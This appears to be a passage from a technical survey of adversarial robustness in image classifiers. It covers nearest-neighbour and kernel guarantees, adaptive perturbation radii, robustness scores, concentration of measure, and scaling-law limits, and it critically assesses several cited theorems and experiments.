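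Kim and Kwon show that the optimal robust error can be very sensitive to the exact positions of the inputs. They place three equally likely inputs of different classes at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and measure distance by adding up the changes in the two coordinates. At e = 1, the attacker can move all three inputs to the origin, so the error is 2/3. If the third input is instead at (−1 − 1/n, 0), it is more than 2 from each of the others, however large n is, and the attacker can no longer make it identical to either. Only the other two inputs can still be made identical, so the error falls to 1/3.

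The jump occurs because the distances are exactly 2e and perturbations are allowed up to the budget but not beyond it. The same effect occurs with two classes when two inputs are exactly 2e apart, since moving them even slightly farther apart reduces the error from one half to zero. In the three-class example, the best classifier also changes abruptly. In the original arrangement it has to give each class a probability of 1/3 at the origin, but after the move it must give the third class zero probability there.

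Kim and Kwon conclude that estimates from samples need extra assumptions to be reliable, since a sample never reproduces the exact positions and probabilities of the distribution. They replace the strict limit on perturbation size with a penalty that rises smoothly with size, such as (distance/e)ᵖ for some p above 1. With this penalty, they bound how much worse a robust classifier computed from N samples is than the best one for the whole distribution. In d ≥ 3 dimensions, their general bound on the average gap shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d). Halving the bound takes 2ᵈ times as many samples, or about 10²³⁶ times as many for MNIST, which has 784 dimensions. A second version of the bound replaces d with a dimension that reflects how much of the space the data occupy and can be far smaller than d.

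## Robustness that varies from point to point

The optimal robust error applies the same perturbation budget to every input. But some inputs are much closer to another class than others are, so a single budget can be too large for some and too small for others. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, call the single radius "artificial" and propose varying it with the data. The problem can be shown with four points on a line.

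| Point | Class | Nearest point of the other class | Distance | Half the distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | A | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | A | 1 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 30 | B | 10 | 20 | 10 |

The class separation is 1, so a perfectly accurate classifier can pass a robustness test at any budget below 0.5. We learn little from such a test about the points at 10 and 30. A classifier that switches from A to B at 29.5 passes, and so does one that switches at 20, but the point at 30 has a robust radius of 0.5 with the first and 10 with the second.

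A test at a budget of 4 has the opposite fault. A classifier that answers A everywhere below 20 gets the point at 1 wrong, yet its robust accuracy of 75% is the best possible. No classifier that gets all four points right can score above 50%, because 0 and 1 are so close together that both fail the test.

### The nearest-neighbour guarantee

The one-nearest-neighbour classifier gives every training point a robust radius of at least half the distance to the nearest training point of another class. This lower bound varies from point to point and doesn't require a perturbation size to be set in advance.

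Let D be the distance from a training point x to the nearest training point of another class, and suppose x moves by a distance t smaller than D/2. By the triangle inequality, the new position is at least D − t from every training point of another class, which is more than its distance t from x. The closest training point is therefore x itself or another point of the same class, so a nearest-neighbor classifier's prediction does not change. This holds in any norm.

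In the example, the classifier's boundaries are at 0.5, 5.5 and 20, and the four robust radii equal the values in the last column. A point's robust radius can also be larger than half its distance to the other class. If class A has points at 0 and 3 and class B has one at 4, half the distance from the point at 0 to class B is 2, but its robust radius is 3.5 because the point at 3 moves the boundary from 2 to 3.5.

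No correct classifier can give a point a robust radius above D, so the nearest-neighbour rule gives every training point at least half of this limit. It does not always give the best combination of radii. With training points at 0, 1, 10 and 30, for example, moving the boundaries at 5.5 and 20 to 1.5 and 18.5 raises the radius at 10 from 4.5 to 8.5 and the radius at 30 from 10 to 11.5. The radii at 0 and 1 stay at 0.5 because the boundary between them has not moved.

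The guarantee extends to new inputs if the training set covers each class densely enough. Suppose a new input is a distance s from the nearest training example of its own class and D from the nearest example of any other class. A perturbation of size t leaves it within s + t of that same-class example and at least D − t from every example of another class, so its robust radius is at least (D − s)/2.

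Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019), in *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, prove the version in which the budget e is the same at every point. If the classes are at least 2r apart and every possible input has a training example of its own class within distance s, the nearest-neighbour rule is robust up to e whenever s is at most 2(r − e). A method that guarantees correct answers only inside balls of radius r around the training examples needs s to be at most r − e. Its training examples must therefore be spaced twice as closely, which can take exponentially more of them as the dimension of the data grows.

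For photographs, s is rarely small enough to give a useful guarantee for new images. The measurements by Yang and colleagues imply that D − s is typically close to zero or negative on CIFAR-10.

### The neighbourhood-preserving classifier

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri define the classifier that such methods should approach with unlimited data. They start from the Bayes classifier, which gives each input that can occur its more likely label. This does not specify a label for inputs that never occur, which include most perturbed inputs.

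Let S₊ be the set of possible inputs for which the label +1 has a probability of at least ½, and S₋ the set of those for which it has a lower probability. The neighbourhood-preserving Bayes optimal classifier answers +1 at x if

distance from x to S₊ ≤ distance from x to S₋

and −1 otherwise. If the labels contain no noise, S₊ and S₋ are the supports of the two classes, and this is the two-class classifier from the existence proof by Yang and colleagues. The new definition also covers noisy labels, where both labels can occur for the same input.

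Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri give each possible input x a robustness region instead of a ball. The region contains every point closer to x than to any possible input that has the other preferred label or exactly even odds. In the example, the region of the point at 1 runs from 0.5 to 5.5, which is 0.5 to the left and 4.5 to the right. Moving the boundary from 5.5 to 1.5 doesn't reduce this point's robust radius, but it puts most of the region on the other side of the boundary.

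Their first theorem shows that the classifier's robust accuracy over these regions equals the Bayes classifier's clean accuracy, so accuracy and robustness no longer conflict. This is true largely by construction, since the regions shrink wherever a conflict would arise. In the distribution that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, a small perturbation of every weak feature still defeats the most accurate classifier, but most inputs have regions too small to contain that perturbation.

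The second theorem is meant to show that the regions are as large as possible, but it is false. It states that no classifier with the same accuracy can be robust over a strictly larger region at every point. In the example, the classifier answers A throughout the regions of 0 and 10, so each point's region can be enlarged to the union of the two. The same is true of 1 and 30. All four regions are then larger, and the classifier is still robust over them. The theorem is false even if the regions must be convex. If one class occupies the two left corners of a square and the other the two right corners, each corner's region can be enlarged to a half-plane.

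An enlarged region may run into another region of the same class, but the proof assumes it must run into one of the other class. A weaker statement holds. If no possible input has exactly even odds, the regions together fill the space except for ties, so any classifier that is correct throughout all of them agrees with the neighbourhood-preserving classifier everywhere except at ties.

Kim, Parviainen and Malde (2020), in *Measuring Adversarial Robustness using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary*, prove a similar uniqueness result for a finite dataset. They confine the attacker to the part of the usual ball that lies within the original point's Voronoi cell, which contains everything closer to that point than to any other data point. Because the cells don't overlap, the ball can grow without limit without reducing accuracy on the dataset. In that limit, only the one-nearest-neighbour classifier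 gets a perfect score, ignoring differences on the cell boundaries. The measure then tests agreement with nearest neighbours, which is a doubtful standard for photographs compared pixel by pixel.

### Which methods converge to it

For κ below 1, the smaller region of x contains the points whose distance to x is less than κ times their distance to the other set. With κ = ½, the region of the point at 10 shrinks from (5.5, 20) to (7, 16.7). A learning method converges to the neighbourhood-preserving classifier if, for every κ below 1, its robust accuracy over these smaller regions approaches the accuracy of the Bayes classifier as the amount of data grows.

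The k-nearest-neighbour rule takes a majority vote of the k closest training examples. Its clean accuracy converges only if k grows without limit while k/n goes to zero, where n is the number of training examples. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that convergence to the neighbourhood-preserving classifier also requires k to grow faster than log n, and that adding this condition is sufficient.

The extra condition is needed because a wrong majority vote anywhere in a region breaks robustness over all of it. Suppose the training points lie on a line and noise flips 20% of the labels. A group of 15 neighbours has only a 0.4% chance of a wrong majority, so clean accuracy barely falls. But a million training points contain about 67,000 separate groups of 15, and around 280 of them will have a wrong majority. With 101 neighbours, the chance for one group is below one in ten billion, and a wrong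 majority anywhere on the line becomes very unlikely. The proof uses inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, where the label at x is +1 with probability x. If k grows only as fast as log n, wrong majorities keep appearing just below ½, and they break robustness over the regions of a fixed share of the inputs.

Kernel classifiers let every training example vote, with a weight K(distance/h) that falls with distance. They converge to the neighbourhood-preserving classifier under four conditions:

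1. K is decreasing and has a finite integral over the input space.
2. The width h goes to zero, while nh^d grows without limit.
3. For every c above 1, K(ct)/K(t) goes to zero as t grows.
4. For every fixed distance t, (n/log n) K(t/h) grows without limit.

The third condition excludes kernels that decay like a power of distance. With K(t) = 1/t⁴ at large t, an example twice as far away gets a sixteenth of the nearer example's weight however small h becomes, so a large distant class can outweigh a small nearby one. An exponential kernel gives the nearer example all the weight as h approaches zero. For that kernel, the fourth condition requires h to shrink more slowly than 1/log n.

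Certain histogram classifiers remain vulnerable to adversarial examples however much training data they have. They divide the input space into cubes, split any cube that contains too many examples, and label each cube by majority vote. A cube outside the support of the data distribution never receives an example, so its label is arbitrary even if it lies next to one of the classes. This doesn't reduce clean accuracy, because real inputs never fall there, but an attacker can move an input into the cube, where it may be misclassified.

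Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri compared two kernels on artificial data made of overlaid circles of different sizes, with 20% label noise. With the exponential kernel, robust accuracy approached the maximum of 80% for κ = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, but more slowly at higher κ, which means larger regions. With a polynomial kernel, clean accuracy was good, but robust accuracy fell further below that maximum as κ grew. Each measurement averaged only three trials of 20 test points, which is enough to confirm the theory's qualitative predictions but not its rates.

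### A loss that follows each point's margin

Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, arrived independently at the same limiting classifier. They summarise a distribution by its margin rate, the share of inputs within a given distance of that classifier's boundary. In the four-point example, the margin rate is zero up to a distance of 0.5, then 50% up to 4.5, 75% up to 10, and 100% beyond.

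The margin rate indicates how large a single budget can safely be. If this rate is at most 5% at budget e, the classifier with the best robust accuracy at e loses at most 5 percentage points of clean accuracy. At a slightly larger budget, the classifier with the best robust accuracy may be a constant one that gets half the inputs wrong, as in the parity problem.

Chowdhury and Urner therefore replace the fixed budget with an adaptive robust loss. Under this loss, a classifier h makes an error at x if it misclassifies x, or if the largest ball around x on which h is constant is smaller than the corresponding ball for the limiting classifier. For the limiting classifier, this loss does not conflict with clean error, hence the title of the published version, *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2022).

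Calculating this loss requires the true distribution, so the version for datasets gives each point a ball whose radius is a fraction c of the distance to the nearest point with a different label. Balls of different classes cannot overlap if c is at most ½, by the same reasoning as in the nearest-neighbour proof. Chowdhury and Urner also draw random points from the balls as additional training data. They prove that a one-nearest-neighbour classifier trained on these points still approaches perfect clean accuracy when labels are noise-free, although the sample size in the theorem grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

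The experiments used small networks and c = ⅔, which is above the value that rules out clashes. The adaptive method had the lowest clean error on all six small real datasets, tying on three. It had the lowest adaptive robust loss on only two, and the network without extra training points did better on the heart disease and Parkinson's data. The differences and the samples are small. On one dataset, the clean errors are all multiples of 1/27, so the difference between 7.4% and 11.1% may be a single patient. The robustness test tried ten random points per ball, which is much easier to pass than a worst-case attack.

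Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network with attacked examples from a ball of fixed radius around each training image. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell replaced the ball with a cell bounded only by training images of other classes, so the attack can go farther where the classes are farther apart. On MNIST, their network had 76.3% accuracy under l-infinity attacks of size 0.4, compared with 2.6% for a network trained with a fixed radius of 0.3.

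Much of that gap comes from the choice of 0.3. Averaged over the budgets tested, accuracy was 0.81 for the adaptive method and 0.67 for the fixed one, but training longer with a fixed budget of 0.4 raised the fixed method's average to 0.76. On CIFAR-10 the two methods tied at 0.29, and the adaptive network had lower clean accuracy but was more robust to larger perturbations. Both attacks in the tests used the network's gradient, and stronger attacks might lower all these figures.

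Other training methods choose a budget for each example from the network's own behaviour. *A Survey of Secure Semantic Communications* (2025) describes two such methods, one of which looks for the budget that maximises the example's margin. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) starts from a base budget of 8/255 and adjusts it according to how the network's confidence in the example ranks. Using confidence avoids a search for nearby images, but how confidence relates to distance depends on the network.

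### A score weighted by difficulty

Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier*, use confidence to turn robust radii into a single score. They set three requirements for a good score:

1. *Monotony.* If two classifiers have the same accuracy and every correctly classified point is farther from the first one's boundary, the first must not score lower.
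2. *Separability.* If every correctly classified point lies on the boundary, the score is zero.
3. *Subset independence.* The score does not depend on which samples of the data it is computed from.

The two usual summaries are the mean and the minimum of the robust radii, with misclassified points counted as zero. Both meet the first two requirements and fail the third. In the four-point example, the nearest-neighbour classifier has a mean radius of 3.875. If the test set had only the points at 0 and 1, the mean and the minimum would both be 0.5. If it had only the points at 10 and 30, the mean would be 7.25 and the minimum 4.5.

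Taken literally, the third requirement is too strong. Clean accuracy fails it too, since leaving out the misclassified examples raises accuracy to 100%. The third requirement also conflicts with the second. If a dataset contains correctly classified points that lie on the boundary, a sample of only those points must score zero, so every other sample must score zero as well. A score that varies little between easy and hard test sets would still be useful when nobody knows how representative a test set is.

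Giraudon and colleagues derive theirs from two-class logistic regression, which turns a linear score f(x) = w·x + b into a probability. For a correctly classified point, let m = |f(x)|.

1. The probability of the correct class is 1/(1 + e^(−m)), so the cross-entropy loss is ℓ = log(1 + e^(−m)).
2. Solving for m gives m = −log(e^ℓ − 1). Call this function of the loss g(ℓ).
3. The distance to the flat boundary is m/‖w‖, so the robust radius is g(ℓ)/‖w‖.

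The robust radius divided by g(ℓ) is therefore 1/‖w‖ at every correctly classified point, easy or hard. The difficulty-weighted score is the average of this ratio over the sample. Misclassified points contribute zero, so the score equals the accuracy on the sample divided by ‖w‖. Even in this case, the score varies from sample to sample if the accuracy does.

Giraudon and colleagues describe the score as the expected radius when harder points are more likely to be selected. But the weights in their formula do not add up to 1. If they did, the score for an error-free classifier would be the harmonic mean of the radii, which does depend on the sample.

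With K classes, the relation is only approximate. The published bounds have their inequality signs reversed. If the nearest boundary is the one with the second-highest-scoring class, the proof shows that the radius lies between g(ℓ)/‖w‖ and (g(ℓ) + log(K − 1))/‖w‖, where w is here the difference between the two classes' weights. For ten classes, the numerators differ by log 9 ≈ 2.2, which matters little when g(ℓ) is large.

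For deep networks, the relation between the radius and g(ℓ) has been measured but not proved. Giraudon and colleagues plotted the radii of 100 MNIST test images against g(ℓ). For logistic regression, a straight line explained 93% of the variance. The relation was also roughly linear, with some outliers, for LeNet5 (a small image network) on MNIST and for ResNet18 (a deeper one) on CIFAR-10.

They then took 100 test images for each network and split them into an easy half, with lower loss, and a hard half, with higher loss. The mean radius was 2.2 times as large on the easy half for LeNet5 and 2.6 times for ResNet18. The difficulty-weighted score differed between the halves by a factor of only about 1.2 for LeNet5, where the hard half scored higher, and about 1.3 for ResNet18.

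The radii in these experiments are larger than the worst-case radii because the search tried only up to 5,000 random directions at each distance. If the boundary is flat, the best of these directions typically has only about 3.7/√d of its length pointing toward it, where d is the input dimension, so the estimates would be about 8 times too large on MNIST and 15 times on CIFAR-10. A constant factor would preserve a linear relationship, but on a curved boundary the factor may vary from image to image.

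### Confidence in the score

A more basic problem is that rescaling a classifier can change its score without changing its robustness. Giraudon and colleagues do not report checking this. Multiplying w and b by 10 in a two-class logistic regression leaves the sign of f(x) the same everywhere, so the boundary, the accuracy and every robust radius are unchanged. But ‖w‖ is ten times larger, and the score falls to a tenth. The numbers below are for one input dimension with the boundary at zero.

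| Weight w | Robust radius | Loss ℓ | g(ℓ) | Radius divided by g(ℓ) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.313 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.049 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.000045 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 3 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 30 | 0.1 |

The score thus measures confidence as well as geometry, and it can rank classifiers in the wrong order. For example, given two points of different classes at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), a classifier with weights (10, 0) has a robust radius of 1 at both points and a score of 0.1. A classifier with weights (0.5, 0.866) has a radius of 0.5 at both points but a score of 1. This violates the first requirement, which Giraudon and colleagues claim holds for any choice of sample weights. The requirement does hold when both classifiers use the same sample weights, but here each classifier's own loss determines them.

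The comparison with support vector machines that motivates the score fails for the same reason. An SVM's margin is 1/‖w‖ because the method scales w so that the closest training point has |f(x)| = 1. Logistic regression does not fix the scale this way. Applying the SVM's scaling to an error-free classifier would make the score equal to the smallest radius in the sample, which is one of the two measures the score was supposed to improve on.

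Confidence may also have affected the comparison between an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and an adversarially trained one. On 60 images, the adversarially trained network had a mean radius about three times as large (7.1 versus 2.4) and a difficulty-weighted score about six times as large (1.49 versus 0.25). The radii show that it was more robust to the perturbations tried, but the further doubling in the score could mean only that it was less confident.

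## Why classifiers trained on separated classes are still fragile

The classes in the CIFAR-10 training set are far enough apart that, by the existence theorem, some classifier labels every training image correctly under all perturbations within the usual l-infinity budget of 8/255. Trained networks do much worse on new images. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended networks, measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed the 98 networks listed there for CIFAR-10 at this budget, which date from 2018 to 2024. Their mean robust accuracy is 53.4%, and the most robust network reaches 75.28%, with a clean accuracy of 93.6%. These figures are upper bounds, because AutoAttack may miss some perturbations that would succeed.

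About 6 points of the best network's 25-point shortfall are errors on unperturbed images, and the attack adds the other 18. Defences also contribute to the errors on unperturbed images. Bunzel compared the defended networks with undefended ones of the same or a similar design and found that the defended ones were, on average, 7.6 points less accurate on these images.

### Attacked images that people misread

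Some of the shortfall could arise because the attacked images no longer show their original class. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). Their best network had a robust accuracy of 73.71%, so it failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions of those images and then the clean versions. They labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, and their accuracy was 25% lower than on the clean ones. GPT-4 classified 44% of the attacked images correctly.

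Assuming people would label the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if two of the four labellers got it right, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. For 39% of these, most labellers chose the same wrong class as the network, so the attack had produced a fairly clear picture of that class.

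Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's score to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. The network still trails people by 17 points, so changes of class explain less than half of its failures. The study is small, and all three labellers belonged to the team. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, and some are hard to recognise even before an attack.

### When high dimension makes attacks unavoidable

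Several researchers have argued that high dimension makes every classifier fragile. Their arguments rest on concentration of measure, a property of many high-dimensional spaces in which almost every point lies close to any set that fills at least half the space. For example, the unit cube contains every image with pixel values from 0 to 1, and at most a fraction exp(−πe²) of its volume lies farther than e from such a set in the l2 norm. At e = 2, this fraction is less than four millionths. For comparison, two random points in a 3,072-dimensional cube are typically about 22.6 apart.

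Shafahi and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, applied this to classifiers. Suppose that the region a classifier assigns to a class fills less than half the cube, and that the probability density of the class never exceeds U. In the form that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues give, the theorem states that for a random input of this class, the classifier is either wrong already or changes its answer within a distance e, with probability at least

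1 − U exp(−πe²) / (2πe)

A class that spreads evenly over the cube has U = 1, and the probability at e = 1 is then 99.3%.

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) instead assumes that a smooth function generates each image from a list of normally distributed numbers, called a latent code. If a classifier gives each of two answers half the time, at least 95% of codes lie within a distance of 2 from a code with the other answer, however many dimensions the codes have. By comparison, two random codes with 100 dimensions are about 14 apart. If the generator stretches distances by a factor of at most L, a change of at most 2L is enough to alter the classifier's answer for at least 95% of generated images.

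Neither result applies to well-separated classes. A smooth generator can turn a cat into a dog through a continuous series of possible images, so the class separation is zero. The first theorem allows separation, but it gives no useful bound when U, the upper limit on the class's density, is large. U must be large if the class occupies little of the cube, because a class confined to a region of volume V has a density of at least 1/V somewhere.

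Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localized at a rate that depends on the perturbation budget. A class is localized at rate a if some region contains at least 1 − b of its probability and has a volume of at most C exp(−ad), where C is a constant and d is the dimension of the input space.

Localization alone is not sufficient, because two localized classes can occupy the same region. The sufficient condition also requires separation, meaning that at most a share c of any class's probability lies within 2e of the other classes' regions. A robust classifier then assigns class i to every point within e of only class i's region. If an input lies in its own class's region and more than 2e from the others, a perturbation of size e leaves it within e of its own region and more than e from the others. The robust error is therefore at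 most b + c, which extends the existence theorem to allow for rare exceptions.

Even when classes meet both conditions, a nearly perfect classifier can be fragile. *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer et al., 2018) studies two classes that lie on concentric spheres. Suppose the radii are 1 and 1.3 and the dimension is 3,072. A sphere has no volume, so both classes are localized, and a classifier with its boundary at 1.15 has a robust radius of 0.15 at every point. Now suppose another classifier is wrong on 0.1% of the inner sphere. The error region of that size that stays farthest from the rest of the sphere is a round cap, and even then half the sphere lies within about 3.09/√3072 = 0.056 of the cap. The 3.09 comes from the normal distribution, where a variable is more than 3.09 standard deviations above its mean 0.1% of the time.

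A clean error of one in a thousand thus limits the typical robust radius to little more than a third of what the separation allows. This happens because concentration within a single class places most correctly classified inputs near the few misclassified ones. Images may not be spread as evenly over their class as points on a sphere, so these numbers cannot be assumed to hold for them. But the example shows that high accuracy on separated classes does not guarantee robustness.

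### The same images at different resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured localization and fragility while varying the dimension. They used photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed (VegSeed), photographs of 30 dishes (Food-30), and pictures from ten AI image generators, to be classified by generator (ResynthDB). They shrank every image to four sizes, from 64 × 64 pixels (12,288 dimensions) to 400 × 400 pixels (480,000 dimensions). Earlier studies had mostly compared different datasets or enlarged MNIST digits by duplicating their pixels.

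To measure localization, they fitted a box around all the images of a class, with its sides aligned to the class's principal directions of variation. They calculated λ = −ln(volume)/d, so a constant positive λ means the volume shrinks exponentially with dimension. The box has zero volume unless there are more images than dimensions. They therefore used smaller images for this measurement, from 32 × 32 to 96 × 96, and created at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, cropping, filtering and otherwise altering the originals.

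For the attacks, they trained 16 networks for each dataset and size, 192 in all, combining four designs with four treatments: no defence, adversarial training, and JPEG compression or denoising of the input. They searched for the smallest l2 perturbation that fooled each network on each image, and recorded for each network the mean squared change per pixel value that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images. The table gives this figure, in units of 10⁻⁵, and the implied total l2 norm for the most robust network at each size.

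| Dataset | Average λ, 32 × 32 | Average λ, 96 × 96 | Mean squared change, 64 × 64 | Mean squared change, 400 × 400 | l2 size, 64 × 64 | l2 size, 400 × 400 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 2.91 | 67 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 2.27 | 32 | 5.7 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 2.70 | 7.1 | 0.31 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The classes became more localized as the resolution rose, yet the mean squared change an attacker needed fell by a factor of 6 to 23.

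With these values of λ, the theorem by Shafahi and colleagues gives no useful bound for small perturbations. For VegSeed at 32 × 32, the volume of the average box is about exp(−2,460), so the density must reach at least exp(2,460). The theorem's lower bound on the probability then stays below zero until e exceeds about 28, which is more than the typical distance between two random points in the cube.

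The boxes in the table enclose only sampled images, and at 96 × 96 they would probably miss most new ones. A new image would fall outside the range of a 30,000-image sample in about two of the 27,648 directions on average. Widening every side by 10% lowers λ by only 0.1, however, so the classes would probably still count as localized. The sufficient condition requires separation between classes as well as localization of each one. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues did not test this condition because they consider it intractable for real images.

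Whether attacks became easier at higher resolution depends on how one measures them. The total l2 size of the perturbation grew with resolution in all three datasets (last two columns), by factors of 1.3 to 2.6. But the l2 distance between the same two pictures grows by a factor of about 6.25 when each side has 6.25 times as many pixels. The robust radius therefore shrank relative to the distance between classes. The mean squared change reflects this because it divides by the number of pixels.

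High dimension does not force this decline. A classifier for 256 × 256 images could begin by averaging each 4 × 4 block of pixels and then apply the network for 64 × 64 images. Averaging cannot increase the mean squared change, because the square of an average is at most the average of the squares. On VegSeed, an attacker would then need a mean squared change of about 67 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ for the best network that the team trained at 256 × 256. (This assumes that block averages resemble the study's own small images, and that its attack came close to the smallest perturbations.)

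Using smaller images would reduce clean accuracy somewhat, since the networks for small images were typically less accurate. The extra accuracy at high resolution probably comes from fine detail that an attacker can alter with small changes. That would fit the especially steep decline on ResynthDB, where the traces that distinguish one image generator from another are likely to be faint. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether geometry, the data or the networks cause the trend, but the averaging argument suggests it is the networks.

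### Class regions that fill the input space

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look for the cause in the regions that networks assign to each class. They consider all inputs for which a network gives a class a probability above 90%. To sample this region, they start from an image of random static and adjust it to raise the probability of the class until it passes 90%. They then estimate how many dimensions the samples occupy with the participation ratio,

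(v₁ + … + v_d)² / (v₁² + … + v_d²)

where v₁ to v_d are the variances along the principal directions. The ratio is d if the samples vary equally in all directions, and 1 if they vary along a single line.

The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, but only about 10 for real photographs of one class. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the network's region for "cat" fills so much of the input space that every picture of a dog lies close to it. In a simplified model where the region is an ellipsoid, the average squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid drops from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid's dimension rises from near zero to 3,072. Among the 18 networks they compared, those with higher robust accuracy had regions of lower dimension, though the ratio was still about 250 for the most robust.

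Targeted attacks, which must produce a particular wrong answer, also support the claim that all class regions come close to every image. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that targeted attacks on VegSeed needed 3.8 times the mean squared change of untargeted ones at 64 × 64 and 2.3 times at 400 × 400, averaged over the target classes. In l2 distance, the region of a chosen class was therefore only 1.5 to 2 times as far away as that of the nearest wrong class.

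A classifier can be robust even if its regions are high-dimensional. Suppose two classes of images differ only in their first pixel, which is 0 in one class and 1 in the other. A classifier that checks whether this pixel exceeds 0.5 has the largest possible robust radius, although each of its regions fills half the input cube and has a participation ratio close to the input dimension d. A robust classifier needs boundaries far from the images that occur, regardless of how much static it assigns to each class.

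Part of the correlation also comes from the sampling method. If a small adjustment turns static into a confident "cat", the samples are still almost pure static, which already has a participation ratio near 3,072. A high ratio then mostly shows that small changes easily alter the network's output. The ellipsoid model has a different problem, which is scale. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, but a perturbation of 8/255 in every pixel value has an l2 size of only 1.7.

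The samples looked like noise to a person for nearly all networks and classes, but for a few classes of the most robust networks, where the ratio fell to between about 80 and 310, they were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer. Robust training evidently makes a network's confidence depend more on features that people can see.

### How large a network robustness requires

The classifier in the existence theorem might be too complex for a network of practical size. In *The Cost of Robustness*, Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) study how many parameters a ReLU network needs to give every input within a distance e of any of N training points that point's label. The answer depends on the ratio ρ = e/r, where 2r is the class separation of the training points. As ρ goes from near 0 to near 1, the task changes from memorising the points to being robust at almost the largest distance the class separation allows.

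The following numbers of parameters are enough for any dataset in the l2 norm, up to constant and logarithmic factors. The middle row allows an arbitrarily small error.

| Robustness ratio ρ | Sufficient number of parameters |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 1/(5N√d) | √N |
| From there to 1/(5√d) | N d^(1/4) ρ^(1/2) |
| From there to 1 | N d² ρ⁴ |

Memorising N points without any robustness already takes about √N parameters, so the robustness in the first row requires no extra parameters. But for 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, that row only covers ρ up to 7 × 10⁻⁸.

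As a lower bound, Kim and colleagues prove that some datasets require a first layer with at least ρ² × min(N − 1, d) units. In one such dataset, one class contains only the origin, and the other contains the d points with one coordinate equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. The closest points of different classes are 1 apart, so r = ½ and e = ρ/2.

1. A first layer with m units, where m is less than d, ignores at least d − m directions of the input space. Moving an input in those directions never changes the network's answer.
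2. The squared lengths of the d points, counting only the directions that the layer does register, add up to at most m. At least one point therefore has a length of √(m/d) or less in those directions.
3. If that length is below 2e = ρ, an attacker can move this point and the origin toward each other until the first layer gives identical outputs for both. The network must then get one of them wrong.

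Avoiding this requires √(m/d) ≥ ρ, or m ≥ ρ²d. Each unit in the first layer has d weights, so the network needs at least on the order of ρ²d² parameters when N exceeds d. The requirement is stricter in the l-infinity norm, where the width must be at least min(N − 1, d) for every ρ above ½. SVHN is in that range, with a ρ of about 0.66 at its usual perturbation budget.

For 50,000 images of CIFAR-10's size and ρ = ½, the l2 bounds put the number of parameters needed between about 2 million and 30 billion, again ignoring constants. The networks in the study by Bartoldson and colleagues had between 6 and 316 million, so we can't conclude from the theory that they are too small. The bounds are also for the worst possible dataset, and photographs may be easier.

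Experiments suggest that network size is not the main obstacle to robustness at present. When Yang and colleagues trained standard networks on the CIFAR-10 test images, the networks could fit those images robustly. Bartoldson and colleagues found that the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its training computation. They used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million parameters on more images, and it reached a robust accuracy of 71.59%, about one point higher.

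### Learning from a finite sample

When classes are well separated, nearest-neighbour and kernel classifiers become robust with enough data and no special training, but histogram classifiers can stay fragile because they label empty cells arbitrarily. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri first proved this in *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020). If the classes overlap, deleting the fewest training points needed to separate the rest restores the guarantee. For two classes, König's theorem gives this same set in the calculation of the optimal robust error.

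Ordinary training of a neural network, like the histogram, doesn't directly constrain the answers between training images. Adversarial training does constrain them within the perturbation budget around each training image. Yang and colleagues found that this works far better on the training images than on new ones. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks had a much larger gap between training and test accuracy under attack than ordinary networks have on clean images. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, narrowed the gap. They took this as evidence that improving robustness requires better generalization rather than greater separation between classes.

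More data does help, but slowly. Bartoldson and colleagues trained hundreds of networks on synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10 and fitted the loss under attack with the formula

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is now the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants that they estimated. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that remains however large both become. A further adjustment accounts for the quality of the synthetic images.

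The best network was trained on 500 million images, 10,000 times as many as in the real training set, and still failed on 26% of the test images. The fitted formula implies that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited, perfect synthetic images. Reaching the human level, also about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024.

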